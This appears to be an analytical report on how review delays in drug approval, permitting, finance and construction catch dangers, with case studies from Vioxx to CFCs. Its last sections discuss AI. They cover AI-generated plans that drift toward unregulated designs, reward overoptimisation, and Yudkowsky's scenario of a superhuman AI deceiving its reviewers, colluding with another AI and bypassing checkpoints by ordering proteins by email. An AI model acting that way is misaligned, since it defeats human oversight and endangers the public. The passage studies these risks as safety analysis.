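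The second result makes it hard to blame speed itself. Simple applications probably finish early while difficult ones take until the deadline, so drugs approved near the deadline could be riskier even if reviewers did nothing differently. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this problem by looking at calendar dates. In several countries, approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and the drugs approved at these times had more reports of serious side effects. These dates have little to do with how difficult a drug is to review, although companies may time some applications around them.

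Together, these studies make it fairly likely that drug reviewers let some dangers through when they finish reviews under pressure, much as patent examiners granted more patents when promotion left them fewer hours for review. The size of the effect is much less certain.

### Dangers found after approval

A safety problem can appear after approval even when the reviewers were careful. The painkiller Vioxx, approved in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of its older users might have had one anyway, so individual reports could not show whether the drug was the cause. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a long placebo-controlled trial showed the extra risk. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

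The length and type of trial also affect how much doctors learn before a drug goes on sale. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while the company continues to study whether patients live longer. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years.

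The 69% figure is much higher than Downing's 32%, but the newer study also counted additions to the ordinary list of warnings. Six drugs received new boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons. Patients with advanced cancer may reasonably accept more uncertainty in exchange for earlier treatment, but some of what was once learned from trial participants is now learned from ordinary patients.

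### Covid-19 vaccines in eleven months

The United States authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Both vaccines still went through a large final trial. The developers saved time by building on years of research on coronaviruses and messenger RNA, the molecule these vaccines use, and by overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. Some animal tests ran alongside the first human trials, and preparations for the final trial began before the earlier phases had finished.

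Early manufacturing changed the schedule just as much. The American government paid for factory capacity and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been thrown away. This put more taxpayer money at risk, but no extra people received a vaccine before the results were in.

The pandemic itself shortened the final trials. A vaccine trial has to continue until enough participants catch the disease, and roughly

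expected cases = participants × infection rate × time

Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants, and its main result was based on 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 of them in the placebo group. If the infection rate had been a fifth as high, the trial would have needed about five times as long to produce as much evidence. The companies saved time by collecting evidence faster, without accepting less evidence on whether the vaccine worked.

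Some checks cannot be sped up. The FDA required vaccine developers to follow at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. White House officials resisted the rule, but the agency published it in October 2020. Trials could also still be stopped despite the rush. AstraZeneca's American trial was paused for more than six weeks while investigators examined a neurological illness in one participant.

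The trials still could not show whether the vaccines had very rare side effects. In October 2020 Johnson & Johnson paused its trial for eleven days after a vaccinated young man developed a blood clot in the brain. Investigators found no clear cause, and one case was weak evidence. The following April, American officials paused the vaccine's use after doctors reported six such clots among nearly seven million recipients. They allowed it again ten days later with a warning. Identifying the risk had taken millions of doses and a system for collecting reports.

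### Priority vouchers and the single trial

In June 2025, the FDA tried a more radical approach, the Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers, which promised companies a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve for drugs that served aims such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, explains that the legal standard for approval stayed the same. Staff could read parts of an application before the rest arrived, so some of the work happened before the official review period began, as it does with reactor designs. They then sent a recommendation to a council of experts, who discussed it with senior officials.

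The first approval came on 9 December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA's expedited drug review activity*. It was for Augmentin XR, an antibiotic that the FDA had first approved in 2002. By March 2026 it had approved four products within the promised two months and rejected one, as BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reported. By November the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual.

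Eight months is only about 6% of the average ten and a half years from the first human trial to approval. The trials still take as long, but outsiders have less time to examine them.

It is too early to say whether the faster reviews missed anything. In Downing's study, half of the first safety events came more than four years after approval. Twelve drugs are also too few to reveal a moderate effect. Suppose 5% of drugs run into serious trouble after a normal review and 15% after a rushed one, as in Carpenter's corrected figures. The chance that all twelve would avoid trouble is 54% at the lower rate (0.95¹²) and 14% at the higher one (0.85¹²). Several of the products were new versions or doses of existing medicines, which makes them an easier test of faster review.

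BioSpace's *FDA's new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many 'uncomfortable'* reports that a senior official interfered in the review of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, which an FDA memo later confirmed. Sanofi reportedly asked to give its voucher back. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, wanted to end the voucher programme because he did not think a few executives should be able to overrule the usual process.

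That may already have happened in practice. On 12 November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the vouchers, although the health department says the pilot is continuing. McGovern notes that the agency has awarded none since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May, and that career scientists again oversee the timetables for the nine drugs still in the programme. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) also describes many vacancies at the agency and the loss of long-serving officials.

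A draft guidance of June 2026 could change what the FDA expects from drug trials. The agency has traditionally asked for two convincing trials to show that a drug works, although since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. According to the law firm analysis in Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, the draft makes one trial the new default, so the agency might have to justify asking for a second. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* instead concludes that the draft endorses no such default, leaves reviewers plenty of discretion and puts more weight on safety data.

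Dropping the second trial could make a large difference. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug passes one trial by luck about once in 40 attempts, but passes two independent trials only once in 1,600. The confirmatory evidence has to make up for this, and Mondaq lists sources ranging from related trials to the biology of the disease and patient registries. A second trial also exposes more people to the drug before approval. If dropping it cuts the number who take the drug from 3,000 to 1,500, the chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 harm falls from 95% to 78%. The FDA can still ask for more patients where safety is in doubt.

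### Deaths from late approval

People who die because a useful drug is still under review rarely know that the delay is the reason, and nobody holds a hearing about their deaths. An official who approves a drug as harmful as thalidomide, however, can expect widespread public blame. Critics of the FDA argue that this difference makes the agency too cautious.

The best-known estimate comes from Dale Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985). He estimated that American delays led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 lives saved because the FDA was stricter than foreign regulators. The sixfold range shows how rough the calculation is. Researchers typically make such estimates by taking a drug that turned out to work and multiplying the lives it could save each year by the years of delay. They assume that doctors would have prescribed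 it promptly.

In 1981, the United States approved the first beta blocker for reducing deaths after a heart attack. Promising trials had been published abroad several years earlier, and some patients almost certainly died because of the wait. But Soumerai and colleagues (1997) found that even around 1990, only 21% of eligible elderly patients in New Jersey were taking a beta blocker after a heart attack. At that rate, an estimate of deaths from the delay would be about five times too high if it assumed that everyone eligible would have received the drug.

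The beta blocker practolol is a poor example of the harm caused by delays in drug approval. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its manufacturer withdrew the tablets in Britain in the middle of that decade because they had seriously damaged some patients' eyes and other tissues. Safer beta blockers offered a similar benefit, so the argument against delay still holds.

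Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied the faster reviews that followed the 1992 law on fees and estimated that the law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the law and companies later withdrew for safety reasons. These figures favour speed, but the economists calculated the gain by converting the estimated dollar value of earlier sales to patients and companies into years of life, rather than by counting patients who lived longer. Their estimate of the loss is deliberately high for the withdrawn drugs but leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

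In the Covid-19 case, three weeks passed between Pfizer's application and the authorisation, and about 40,000 Americans died of the disease in that time. An immediate decision would have saved some of them, but only a small fraction, since doses were scarce and protection took weeks to develop. Outside advisers used part of the three weeks to question the data in public, which may have made people more willing to take the vaccine, but nobody has measured whether this saved more lives than were lost because of the wait.

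The harm from waiting depends heavily on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what risk of approving a useless drug would minimise the total harm from wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting drugs. The conventional limit is 2.5%. They calculated 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly. The 2026 draft guidance moves slightly in this direction. It states that weaker statistical evidence may sometimes be enough, and that the usual threshold may be too lenient when a drug seemed unlikely to work in the first place.

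## Financing, procurement and construction

A power station or chemical plant that has its permits still needs money, equipment and builders. Financing, procurement and construction often take longer than the official reviews, and many more people handle some part of the plan. Most of them want to know whether the project will be profitable, finish on time or match its drawings, so only some of the faults they find could hurt anyone.

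### What lenders and insurers check

Before a bank lends, it carries out due diligence, an investigation of anything that could stop the borrower from repaying. Lawyers read the permits and contracts, and analysts calculate whether the borrower could still repay if prices fell or the plant was finished late. The bank's independent engineer, whom the borrower usually pays, judges the contractors' record. The engineer also visits during construction, because the bank pays out the loan in instalments and wants proof of progress before each one. This gives the bank some power to stop the work long after it has agreed to the loan.

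How closely lenders examine a plant depends on the type of loan. In project finance, the owner sets up a separate company for the plant, and lenders can normally claim only that company's assets and income, so they have good reason to study the plant. A bank that lends to a large, healthy corporation will probably get its money back even if one plant fails, so it mostly studies the corporation's accounts.

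Lenders have more reason to worry about a boiler that might explode, which threatens the loan as well as the neighbours, than about a plant that slowly contaminates a village's groundwater, because the plant's owner may still repay on time. Limited liability widens this gap between investors' losses and the total harm. In an earlier example, a project gained 100 with a probability of 99% and lost 10,000 otherwise, so building it was worth −1 on average. If the company that owns it goes bankrupt after losing 1,000 and other people bear the rest of the damage, the same project is worth 99 − 10 = 89 to the company, and competent due diligence reviewers would recommend it.

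Liability insurance closes part of the gap, because the insurer has to pay for harm to others, up to the limit of the policy. Insurers can be good inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, combined insurance with regular inspections at a time when American boilers often exploded. But insurers would not cover the full damage from a reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability through the Price-Anderson Act, so that companies could build reactors despite the danger to the public that insurers had recognised.

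Besides assessing whether a loan will be repaid, some banks check large projects for harm to people and the environment under the Equator Principles, a voluntary code from 2003. The standards it relies on call for outside experts to review dams whose failure could endanger communities. Four of the largest American banks withdrew from the code in 2024.

### A licensed reactor without a decision to build

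The owner's board commits most of a project's money at the final investment decision. Dow has not made that decision for its four reactors at Long Mott, although the NRC issued the construction permit in November 2026. According to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*, Dow still has to do more engineering and take the project to its board. The company expects to consider a preliminary decision in 2027 and would make the final one later.

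When Dow applied for the permit, it said construction could begin once it had confirmed that it could deliver the project "while achieving its financial return targets" (Dow, 2025). After the permit was granted, a Dow executive listed the criteria as competitiveness, execution readiness and capital affordability, according to Port Lavaca Wave. None of these directly concerns danger to the neighbours, though readiness depends partly on how complete the design is. Dow can reasonably leave radiation safety to the NRC, but if its board spends a year considering the price of steam, that time should not be counted as safety review. The most useful scrutiny during the wait will probably come from X-energy's engineers, who may discover mistakes as they finish the design.

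Public money makes the financial test easier to pass. BIC Magazine's *Dow and X-energy get additional $1B for Texas nuclear project* reports that the Department of Energy will contribute up to $2.15 billion on a 50/50 cost-sharing basis. There are good arguments for subsidising the first plant of its kind, but the subsidy also reduces the companies' losses if the design performs poorly.

### Financiers who withdrew over harm to others

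There are few documented cases of financiers abandoning a project because of harm to third parties, and in the best-known ones the owner built it anyway. In 2009 the German, Austrian and Swiss agencies that insure exports pulled out of the Ilisu Dam in Turkey because the government had not met their conditions on resettlement, the environment and cultural heritage. Turkey borrowed from Turkish banks instead. It began to fill the reservoir in 2019 and flooded the ancient town of Hasankeyf.

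India did much the same with the Sardar Sarovar Dam. It gave up the rest of its World Bank loan in 1993, after an independent review criticised the treatment of displaced people, and finished the dam with other money. In Australia, many banks and insurers refused to support Adani's Carmichael coal mine, mostly because of its effect on the climate. Adani paid for a smaller mine itself and exported the first coal at the end of 2021.

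In all three cases, campaigners had publicised the harm for years before the financiers acted. There seems to be no well-documented case in which a lender's engineer or a private insurer ended a large project by discovering a hidden danger to third parties. Some discoveries may have stayed private, since due diligence reports are confidential and a borrower who gets a warning may simply change the design. Still, there is little evidence that lenders can be counted on to protect third parties.

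### Years in a factory queue

Procurement, or purchasing, starts with a specification of what the equipment has to do. The buyer may then hold a tender, in which suppliers compete for the order. Buyers also qualify suppliers, which means checking that a factory can make the part reliably, and they can find dangers this way. POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix* describes how difficult it is to qualify suppliers of advanced turbine blades, some of which are single metal crystals. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, warns that bringing in new suppliers too quickly could reduce quality and shorten the life of components.

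Most of the lead time has little to do with such checks. Large gas turbines now take more than five years from order to delivery, and smaller ones take 18 to 36 months, according to Noble. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026) cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimate that the average wait rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025. The firm expects waits to start falling by 2027. The longest waits reach seven years, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production*.

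Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are also scarce. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* cites a survey from the second quarter of 2025 in which the average wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid. It adds that some brokers deny a real shortage and blame buyers' purchasing habits. More recently, pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years.

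During most of this time, the factory is building equipment for other customers, and nobody there is studying the buyer's power station. According to pv magazine, some developers buy production slots before they have settled on a site, so part of the wait can pass before there is a complete plan to examine. The main check comes at the end, when technicians test the finished machine, often with the buyer's engineers watching. A transformer, for example, may have to withstand a simulated lightning strike. These tests check the machine against its specification, so they don't show whether the specification was right for the site.

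In the detection model, the detection rate during the queue is therefore close to zero, and the wait helps mainly when regulators or outsiders are already looking for danger. National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* notes that equipment can determine when a project starts even if the utility has approved and funded it.

### Faster government purchasing

Public bodies must follow purchasing rules that don't bind private owners, and the United States is rewriting its federal ones. In April 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, to remove most of what the law did not require. Agencies adopted the shorter text through temporary deviations from the old rules, ahead of a formal rulemaking. The Defense Department's version took effect on 1 February 2026.

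In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also reorganised weapons buying to put more emphasis on fast delivery and existing commercial products. Under a defence law passed the next month, many suppliers must certify their cost data only on contracts above $10 million, up from $2.5 million.

Rules on bidding and cost data mainly protect taxpayers and rival suppliers. Relaxing them may lead to higher prices or favouritism, but it removes few chances to notice that a product is dangerous. Cuts to testing are more worrying. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half. The office oversees trials of new weapons under realistic conditions, so the cut could let more faults through even if every programme kept its old schedule.

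### Inspection and commissioning

City inspectors, specialists hired by the owner and the contractor's own staff all check construction work. At a hold point, the crew cannot continue until an inspector approves the completed work. Hold points are most useful just before work becomes hard to see, such as before concrete is poured over steel bars.

During commissioning, engineers test the parts first, then systems such as cooling, and finally the whole plant. This is a form of staged exposure, but many ordinary structures go into use without anyone loading them to their design limit.

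Construction can also add dangers, because builders rarely follow the original drawings in every detail. If a part is unavailable or hard to install, a contractor may propose a substitute. The fabricator, which cuts and joins the steel, makes its own detailed shop drawings, and the design engineer is supposed to check them.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway directly below it, and each walkway rested on its own nuts. The fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the upper rod held the fourth-floor walkway and the lower rod hung from that walkway's beams.

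The effect resembles two people hanging from a rope. If both grip the rope, each grip supports one body. If the lower person instead holds the upper one's legs, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's grip, which corresponds to the upper connection, has to support two bodies.

*Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang et al., 1982), the official federal inquiry, found that the original connection design would also have violated the building code. It would have had about 60% of the required strength, enough to hold the estimated 63 people on the two walkways that evening. After the change, the connection failed at 31% of the required strength.

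The shop drawings date from early 1979, about two and a half years before the collapse, and are stamped as reviewed by the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) reports that the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, approved the change without the necessary calculations, and that neither he nor his superior, Jack Gillum, reviewed the shop drawings. A technician checked only sizes and materials, although the firm's policy required more for such a critical connection.

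Duncan later testified that he had expected the fabricator to design the connection. The fabricator thought Duncan had already designed it, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals' decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988). Duncan's preliminary sketches included information about the loads, but the final drawings left some of it out. Missouri revoked both engineers' licences and their firm's certificate.

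There were other chances to find the fault. In August 1979 the owner's inspectors reported that they could not reach the hanging walkways to check their bolts. In October part of the lobby roof fell during construction, and the architect asked Gillum to review the design of the whole lobby. The court found that he never did the review and misled the owner and architect about it. The city's surviving review notes on the walkways concern fire protection and led to an agreement to cover the steel with fire-resistant boards, which also hid the connections from anyone walking below.

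Marshall and colleagues found that poor materials and workmanship played no significant part in starting the collapse, and that the structure generally matched the shop drawings. Inspectors looking for bad welds or departures from those drawings would therefore have missed the main fault. A competent engineer could have found it by calculating the load on one connection. Loading the structure with sandbags up to the intended load, with nobody underneath, would almost certainly have exposed it too.

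The detection model assumed that every danger was there at the start. If construction adds new ones, a longer building phase makes a project safer only if people find faults faster than they create them. Suppose that, with the earlier invented numbers, 3 in 100 plans contain a recognisable danger and two years of review reduce this to 0.9. Construction then finds 5% of the remaining dangers per year:

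0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 dangers per 100 projects per year

If changes during construction introduce more than about one recognisable danger a year for every 2,200 projects, the number of dangers will start to rise. A few badly reviewed changes would be enough to cancel out the protection from years of ordinary inspection.

### Colossus and the trailer-mounted turbines

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a data centre for training AI models, in a former appliance factory in Memphis. The company says this took 122 days. xAI was converting an existing building, so this isn't comparable to the time it takes to build a new power station or chemical plant.

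The local grid could not immediately supply enough power, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It ran as many as 35 of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The civil rights organisation NAACP argued that they needed air pollution permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15. Outsiders noticed the turbines quickly, partly by photographing them from the air, but that did not give anyone the authority to switch them off.

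The dispute then moved to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines for a second data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line. In July 2025 the state regulator wrote that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on trailers, and it did not require permits for them.

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, when at least 27 turbines were on site. Engadget's *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution* reports that the company kept adding turbines despite the lawsuit. By October the dispute covered 69, according to Infobae's *Avanza la demanda contra xAI de Elon Musk por contaminar* (2026). The plaintiffs say the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with fine particles and formaldehyde. The Justice Department asked the court to end the case, arguing that the data centre was important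 to national security.

Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's request on 19 October 2026. On 30 October she denied xAI's own motion to dismiss and held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" exempt from permits under Mississippi's air pollution plan. That ruling did not order xAI to switch off any turbines. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that she had yet to rule on a preliminary injunction, which could restrict the turbines while the case continues.

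In August the company announced that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). Meanwhile, the state regulator has let some of the temporary turbines run for another five months. Air pollution causes harm gradually, so a late order to stop would still prevent some of it. If the turbines had risked a single large disaster, such an order might have come too late.

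### What an owner can skip by paying cash

An owner with enough cash doesn't need a lender, so no bank's engineer reviews the project and the owner doesn't have to wait for a loan to close. In the solvent plant example, the company waited until month 18 for its money. A cash buyer could have ordered the reactors in the first month, before permit officials had finished reviewing the application. Private owners can also choose a supplier without a tender and skip any insurance that neither the law nor their contracts require.

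A rich buyer can also shorten the wait for equipment by paying extra for an earlier factory slot, renting or buying second-hand. Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has started making its own turbine blades.

A company that funds a project with its own cash still needs permits, building inspections and, for a reactor, an operating licence. But it can more easily start before it is clear whether the project is legal, and keep going during a lawsuit. If a company depends on a loan, its bank may refuse to release the next instalment while a court decides whether the plant is legal.

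Owners who pay for everything themselves have more to lose from an honest mistake than a company that can go bankrupt and leave the bank with the debt, so they may hire better engineers. But they have no lender's engineer, who may be the only outsider who would have seen the whole design and had no reason to please the owner. That is a problem if the owner is overconfident or has a harmful aim. A regulator could require these owners to hire an equally independent reviewer, who could work while the equipment is waiting to be built.

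## Dangerous plans that the lead times do not catch

A plan to build a power station needs permits and inspections even if the company pays cash, but many other plans need neither. The table gives rough estimates, mainly for the United States, of the time between a finished design and its first use.

| Type of plan | Time to first use | Who has to approve it first |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Minutes to weeks | Usually only the developer; an app store may take a day |
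| Trading program | Minutes to weeks | The firm itself, with automatic limits on its orders |
| Small manufactured goods | Two months to a year | Nobody for most products; children's products need outside tests |
| Exempt construction, such as many farm buildings | One to six months | Often nobody, though other rules may cover what is inside |
| Large regulated plant | Four to fifteen years | Environmental, safety and building authorities, and often a lender |

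Some of the fastest plans can do a lot of damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and airlines and hospitals had to cancel flights and operations. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because a technician had not installed new code on one of eight servers. In the hour and a half before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

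Dangerous buildings can also face few delays before construction. In April 2013 about 30 tons of fertiliser exploded in a wooden warehouse in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The county had no fire code that would have required sprinklers or safer storage bins. By contrast, a solar farm on federal desert land may wait years for environmental review, although even its worst failure would kill few people.

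Lead times partly reflect danger. Reactors and drugs face long reviews because people know they can kill. But lead times also depend on how much land a project takes, how many neighbours object and which past disasters led to new rules. Categorical exclusions from detailed environmental review are based on the usual effects of a type of project, not on the worst it could do.

Reviews also tend to look at one site or product at a time, while the total harm depends on the number of copies. The owner of a chemical plant can't quickly build a second one, but importers sold about half a million hoverboards in the United States before a large July 2016 recall, issued because the batteries could catch fire.

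Low friction also makes repairs faster. CrowdStrike replaced its update within hours, while a badly designed dam may take years to fix. The plans to worry about are those that spread quickly and cause irreversible harm.

### Why fast results favour plans that need no approval

A user can end up with a plan that regulators never review without intending to avoid them. Suppose one in ten designs for some purpose needs no permit. An engineer who draws three designs has a 27% chance of producing at least one that needs no permit (1 − 0.9³). An AI that produces fifty has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If the user then picks the design that will be ready first, it will almost always be one that needs no permit.

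An AI could also learn during training to prefer plans that need little approval, even without knowing what a permit is for. If developers reward it for plans that worked, nearly all the successes in the training data will come from such plans, because developers learn the result of a software plan within a day but the result of a power station only after ten years.

Speed is also a poor measure of quality, and optimising a poor measure can make results worse. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained language models against a fixed, imperfect score. The score kept rising, but the true quality of the answers rose at first and then fell. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on plans for physical projects, so the drift toward lightly regulated plans is still a prediction.

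People already find ways to avoid a full review, as Edison did when it replaced the steam generators at San Onofre. Medical devices are a more common case. American law lets companies sell many devices without a clinical trial if they are similar enough to one already on the market. Companies use this route for most new devices of moderate risk, and DePuy, a maker of artificial joints, broke no rule by using it for a metal hip in 2005. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. By then surgeons around the world had implanted about 93,000 hips of this model and a related one.

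The drift toward exemptions can do good when the exemption depends on the harm itself. Many American factories keep their emissions below the threshold for a stricter air permit, which makes the air cleaner. It causes trouble when the exemption depends on something other than the harm, such as whether a turbine is mounted on a trailer.

### The fusion generator

A well-known example of a harmful plan from a helpful AI is *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. A user asks GPT-N, an imagined future language model, to design a cheap and simple fusion generator to build in his garage. The design works. He powers his house with it and shares the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean energy.

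The user never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but it didn't mention the risk because he didn't ask. Once the design is in wide use, other people will work out the conversion sooner or later, and from then on anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon in a garage.

Nobody in this story is malicious, and the AI does not lie. Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions, because people often don't know what those questions are. He thinks an AI's designers should deal with the problem, since they need to get it right once, whereas users need to get it right every time. If users remember to ask about weapons 99% of the time, the chance that nobody forgets across 100 dangerous designs is only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). A commenter objected that the 1% could shrink, since accident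 rates have fallen for centuries as people learned from their mistakes. That is plausible for accidents that people survive and study.

Another commenter pointed out that a weapon takes more than a design. The builder also needs materials, a hiding place and a lot of electricity, which could attract attention. This holds for ordinary nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is getting the uranium or plutonium. It is less convincing here, because the scenario assumes that the generator has already made the hard part cheap. If millions of households own one, someone who buys the parts to build a weapon no longer stands out.

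The point of no return also comes unusually early, when the plans go online. After that, the harm is nearly impossible to prevent, even though people might take months to build the first copies. Permits mostly control what people build, but this danger spreads when people share the plans.

### What a standing list of questions would catch

A licensing office might have helped by asking on a form whether anyone could turn the generator into a weapon. The user would have passed the question to GPT-N and received a true answer within a minute. American law already forbids the NRC to license a reactor if doing so would harm national security, so its reviewers have to consider more than accidents. The benefit comes from asking the question, and a two-year review that didn't ask it might have missed the danger.

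In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to withhold details of experiments that had made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. The government had paid for the research, which was already finished. The board later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. In March of that year the government introduced a list of 15 dangerous agents and seven types of experiment. Funding agencies had to check projects against the list so that someone would consider the risks before the money was spent.

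A list would miss the imagined user, who publishes his plans before he applies for anything and so never sees the form. Even a government that knows about a dangerous document may fail to contain it. In March 1979 a federal court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

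Reviewers may also give a correct answer to the wrong question. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes this problem in checking AI-produced research, where a proof checker can correctly accept a proof of a statement other than the one the scientist cares about. In 2023 the NRC decided to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials rather than as reactors, so a reviewer of the garage generator would look mainly at shielding and radioactive fuel. The reviewer might approve the machine and be right that it is safe to live next to.

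Most importantly, someone has to think of a question before it can go on the list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) similarly argues that checking is easy only once somebody has specified what counts as correct, and that language models are worse at writing the specification than at applying it. A standing list passes on what earlier reviewers learned. It would probably have caught the bomb, because governments have worried about nuclear weapons for eighty years, but it wouldn't catch a new kind of harm.

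### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were such a case. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, and his colleagues found a replacement in 1928. In 1930 Midgley showed other chemists that it was neither very poisonous nor flammable by breathing it in and blowing out a candle with it. Toxicity and flammability were the sensible things to check at the time, and CFCs deserved to pass. They were later used in air conditioners, foam and spray cans too.

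In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock used a very sensitive detector to measure CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, almost as far as Antarctica. He thought they were harmless. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs survive until they drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. By 1974 factories were making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year.

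No plausible review would have lasted from 1930 to 1974. As a rough illustration, suppose the discovery had been equally likely in any year, with an average wait of 44 years. A ten-year delay would then have had a 20% chance of revealing the danger in time:

1 − e^−(10/44) ≈ 20%

Even this is too optimistic, because scientists in the 1930s lacked the detector and much of the chemistry. Molina and Rowland also started from Lovelock's measurements, which he could make only because people had already released so much of the gas. A small trial would not have revealed the danger either, since a thousand leaking refrigerators do no measurable damage to the ozone layer.

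CFCs damaged the ozone layer slowly enough that governments could still act decades after production began. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. The protection came from monitoring the atmosphere and from the power to stop production that was already under way.

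Reviewers can ask about warning signs without knowing what the harm will be. For a new gas, they could ask where it goes after it leaks and how long it lasts. In 1930 nobody could have answered those questions about CFCs, which might have been a reason to start measuring. European law already lets regulators restrict some chemicals because they last a very long time and build up in living things, even without proof of a particular harm. CFCs last a very long time but don't build up in living things, so the rule would not have covered them.

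### Whether people can check a superhuman plan

In the examples so far, nobody tries to hide the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a much harder case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He imagines an AI that is far more capable than people and doesn't care about their welfare. Its developers ask it for a plan powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. They intend to read the plan and carry it out only if it looks safe.

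Yudkowsky thinks human review of the plan would fail. He argues that people need the AI's plan because it draws on knowledge about the world that they lack, and without that knowledge they can't work out what the plan will do. If they could follow every effect, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field, and its plan would not be powerful enough. He compares the reviewers to people in the thirteenth century who see the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics.

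He adds that an AI that understands its situation can choose its answers to deceive the reviewers. A second AI might not help, since the two could make a deal at people's expense. A deceptive AI also would not need to go through years of permits. In his example, it orders custom proteins by email and persuades one person who doesn't know their purpose to mix them, so the only checkpoint is the company that fills the order.

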